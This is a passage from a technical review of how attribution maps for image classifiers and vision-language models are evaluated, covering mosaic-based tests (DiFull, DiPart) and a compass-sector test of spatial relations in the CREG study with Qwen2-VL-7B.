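Classifiers learn from single photographs, usually with one main subject. A mosaic has four subjects and two sharp seams, so the network may process it differently from a normal image. An attribution method could then do badly on mosaics but well on normal images, or the reverse.

Fresz and colleagues reply that each photograph in their mosaics comes from the training data and keeps the size used in training. The mosaics still differ from the training images in their seams and combinations of subjects. Fresz and colleagues also measured the classifiers' accuracy on the mosaics and considered it high enough for the test to be meaningful.

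In the ImageNet mosaics, the target class filled half the image. ResNet-50 included it among its five most likely labels 87% of the time, but VGG-11 did so only 59% of the time. With the cats and cars, ResNet-50's top label was "tabby" or "sports car" in only 44.5% of cases, though some of the other labels may have been near misses, such as another kind of cat. Still, when a classifier doesn't recognise the target, it is hard to say what a correct map should look like.

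DiFull gives stronger evidence because the network processes each photograph separately, without seams, but it requires an artificial arrangement of classification heads that nobody uses in practice. Rao and colleagues also tested DiPart, which keeps the mosaic whole and restricts each head to the features at its own cell's location. Some information can leak across the seams in DiPart, but the methods scored much as they did on DiFull. The failures on DiFull, such as Grad-CAM's, therefore probably do not come from cutting the mosaic apart.

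Neither version deals with the choice of photographs. Images classified with 99% confidence are likely to be clear, typical examples, and a method's maps may be worse on the doubtful cases that people most want explained. Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left transformers for later work.

### Moving the reference point

Some maps are meant to explain a relation between two objects, which a mosaic of separate photographs cannot test. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a bottle, or above or below it. They divided the area around the reference object, here the bottle, into eight compass sectors. They then added up the map's values in each sector, giving less weight to distant parts, and took the sector with the largest total as the map's direction. The error is the angle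 between this direction and the true direction to the cup. Random maps have an error of about 90°.

On 300 pairs of objects from COCO, the best attribution method had an error of 49.4° with Qwen2-VL-7B. A control that filled the target's box had an error of 15.0°. The attribution maps clearly beat chance, but this could be due to the picture's layout rather than the relation in the question.

To test this, Tan and colleagues kept the maps the same and moved the centre of the compass. If the maps were organised around the reference object, the error should be lowest when the compass is centred on that object.

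| Centre of the compass | Error, COCO pairs | Error, Visual Genome pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference object | 58.1° | 54.4° |
| Random position | 54.0° | 50.4° |
| Background position | 49.0° | 49.6° |

Errors were slightly lower from the other positions than from the true centre, though the difference was not significant for the random positions.

As Tan and colleagues note, a map that marks only the target would give the same result, because it points to the target from anywhere, so this does not prove that the maps are bad. Geometry may also improve the scores from background positions. From a corner of a picture, everything lies within a 90-degree angle, so almost any map points roughly the right way. Scoring a centre map from the same positions would show how much of the improvement comes from geometry.

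An edge map could also get a low error from every centre if the target had the strongest edges. In the same study, Tan and colleagues ran a different check that would detect this. They left the picture unchanged and computed the map for each of the four possible answers. An edge map is identical for all four, so it can match only one of them and would score 25%. The attribution maps scored 24.9%.

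The compass can detect a direction when a map contains one. The researchers mixed artificial maps of the target's position with a wedge pointing 90° away from it, and once the wedge made up 30% of the mixture, the compass followed it in 63% of cases. The real maps respond to the wording of the question, since swapping its two objects turned their direction by 98.5° on average. The turn should have been about 180° if the maps followed the relation completely.
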